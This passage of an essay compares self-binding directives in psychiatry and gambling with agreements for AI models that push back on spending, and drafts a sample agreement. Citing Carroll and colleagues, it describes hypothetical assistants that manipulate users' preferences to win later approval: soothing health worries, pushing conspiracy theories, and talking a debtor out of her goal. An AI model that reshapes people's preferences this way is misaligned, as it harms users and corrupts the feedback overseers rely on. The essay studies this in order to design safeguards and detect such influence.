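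The French directives recorded preferences and had no formal legal framework. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* describes a stricter kind, the *self-binding directive*, in which people consent in advance to compulsory treatment and can't revoke that consent in the circumstances they wrote it for. Dutch law has allowed this since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that few people complete one and doctors rarely use them to provide compulsory care, so there is less evidence about them than about less strict commitments.

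*Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) compares the rules in three countries. The table lists them alongside the two British arrangements for gamblers, Gamstop and bank blocks on gambling payments.

| Arrangement | Who can lift it |
|---|---|
| Bank's gambling block | The cardholder, at any time, but most banks keep blocking payments for another 48 or 72 hours |
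| Gamstop ban | Nobody during the chosen term, then the person, by telephone |
| German advance refusal of treatment | The person, without formalities; clinicians only if they have good reason to doubt that it is valid or applies |
| Swiss psychiatric directive, during involuntary commitment | Clinicians, who need only take it into account |
| Dutch self-binding directive | The person, but only by meeting the conditions for writing one, including an assessment of capacity |

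The German and Dutch rules differ for a good reason. A German patient who cancels a refusal of treatment by mistake gets treated, which is usually the safer error. A Dutch patient who could cancel during a manic episode would lose the agreement's protection just when they needed it. How hard it should be to leave an agreement therefore depends on what happens to someone who leaves by mistake. If the man with the email drops his coach by mistake, he gets one more reassurance, so leaving should be easy.

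The Dutch rules also require a judge to authorize the compulsory treatment and a second, independent psychiatrist to review the case, safeguards that a chat app lacks. Even so, according to *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, the main worry about such directives is how to be sure that the person has lost the capacity to decide. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* proposes enforcing them only when an assessment shows that the person has lost this capacity.

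If the woman with the credit cards tells an assistant that she has changed her mind and wants the car, she may be acting on impulse, or she may have found a job she can't reach by bus. The assistant shouldn't claim to know which. Copying the bank's delay is safer because it works without anyone judging her state of mind.

### Why later approval is weak evidence of consent

A company might try to avoid all this by asking users afterward whether they were glad the assistant had pushed back, but an assistant can change the preferences by which people later judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Its makers have trained it to maximize her future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries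 about her health works better than encouraging good habits, so she ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied.

The numbers in this example are invented. The woman with the credit cards wants to clear her debt, and a company could give her one of three assistants. The first tells her each month what her debt costs. The second reminds her of the debt whenever she wants to buy something. The third keeps telling her that everybody owes money, until she stops minding. Each score compares having that assistant with having none.

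| Assistant | Her score while she still wants to clear the debt | Her score once debt no longer bothers her |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost | +2 | +1 |
| Constant reminders | +5 | −3 |
| Reassurance | −6 | +8 |

The first two assistants don't change her preferences, so a year later she would score them +2 and +5. Reassurance does change them, so she would score it +8. A company that chose based on later approval would pick reassurance, although she would have hated the idea when she signed up.

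A longer follow-up doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. By his original preferences, the first exposure is worth −100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up his satisfaction at each step, one exposure totals −100 points and three total +100. A system that plans further ahead therefore has more to gain from influencing him.

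Following people's original preferences isn't safe either, because they may have good reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot followed those preferences, it would encourage the patterns. Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards, and each one could either reward bad influence or make the assistant too cautious to be much use.

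Their own cautious standard is that an assistant should be at least as good as having no assistant, judged by every set of preferences the person might come to have. In the table above, only the monthly cost passes. In many situations, only leaving the person alone would pass.

Approval can also rise without manipulation. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite research showing that people often come to value an option more simply because they chose it, so someone who picked the coach may like it partly for that reason. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, write that a legitimate change of preferences remains hard to tell from undue influence, especially when someone feels close to the assistant and nobody intended the change.

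Education faces the same objection, because schools change what people value, often deliberately. Kanwal and Tran mention fairness, tolerance and self-regulation as values that institutions openly try to develop. A graduate who is glad that her school taught her to love poetry is also judging the school by a preference it gave her. But outsiders can see what schools are doing. Parents can read the syllabus, inspectors can sit in on lessons, and voters can replace the people in charge. This oversight hasn't always stopped schools from indoctrinating children, but it gives people whom the school didn't shape a chance to object. Assistants are harder for outsiders to check, because they talk to each user in private and their makers may change them next month.

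### A sample agreement for a spending assistant

Advance consent from the woman with the credit cards would be better than approval afterward. She could agree to terms like these on a calm day, before she goes looking for a car.

| Term | What she and the company agree |
|---|---|
| Goal | She wants to pay off £3,000 on two cards by the end of June. Only she can change this goal, and the assistant may not replace it with a broader one such as "financial health". |
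| Permitted pushback | If she asks for help with borrowing more than £200, the assistant may tell her the cost and disagree once, with reasons. It may wait 24 hours before comparing loans. It may not hide a cheaper loan, comment on purchases she makes without borrowing, or delay anything she calls urgent. |
| Expiry | The agreement ends after three months, or sooner if the company replaces the model. It doesn't renew itself. |
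| Exit | She can cancel with one message and no explanation. A 24-hour wait that has already begun still runs, unless she says the matter is urgent. |
| Follow-up data | If she agrees separately, the company asks about her card balances, other debts and missed payments after three and nine months. It doesn't link the answers to her conversations, and it deletes them after a year. She gets the same service if she declines. |
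| Company's interests | The company takes no commission from lenders. |

The exit is much easier than Gamstop's because a mistaken exit would do her less harm. There is an expiry date because she may change her mind for good reasons. Because she stated her goal in the spring, she and the company can later compare her debts with that goal, as well as with how she feels about them in the summer.

A 24-hour wait could still make her lose a new job if her old car breaks down the day before she starts. The exception for urgent matters prevents that, but it also lets her call every purchase urgent. Rewording the exception can't fix this. The company has to decide whether it is worse to delay an urgent purchase or to allow one that isn't urgent, and here the delay is probably worse.

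She could also open another company's assistant, much as banned gamblers go to foreign sites. That assistant would have no information about her cards and might give her worse advice. A shared register would close this loophole, but it would require every company to know who had signed up and for what.

A controlling partner could set up the agreement on a user's phone, or stand over her while she accepts it. British banks won't let anyone put a gambling block on a relative's card without power of attorney. But an assistant may be unable to tell who is typing, which is another reason to make leaving the agreement quick and private.

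She might pay off the cards by borrowing from her sister or skipping the rent. She would have met the goal, but the company would learn about the new debt only if she mentioned it when asked.

An assistant could talk a user out of her goal without anyone breaking the agreement, and this failure would be the hardest to notice. Suppose she wants to pay off her debt. Over several weeks, while answering her questions, the assistant remarks that most people carry some debt. In May she changes her goal to "feeling relaxed about money", and in June she reports that she is delighted. To detect this, the company could randomly assign people who sign the agreement to one of two versions of the assistant and count how many in each group drop their original goal. If many more do so with one version, the company should suspect that the assistant talked them out of it, however pleased they are.
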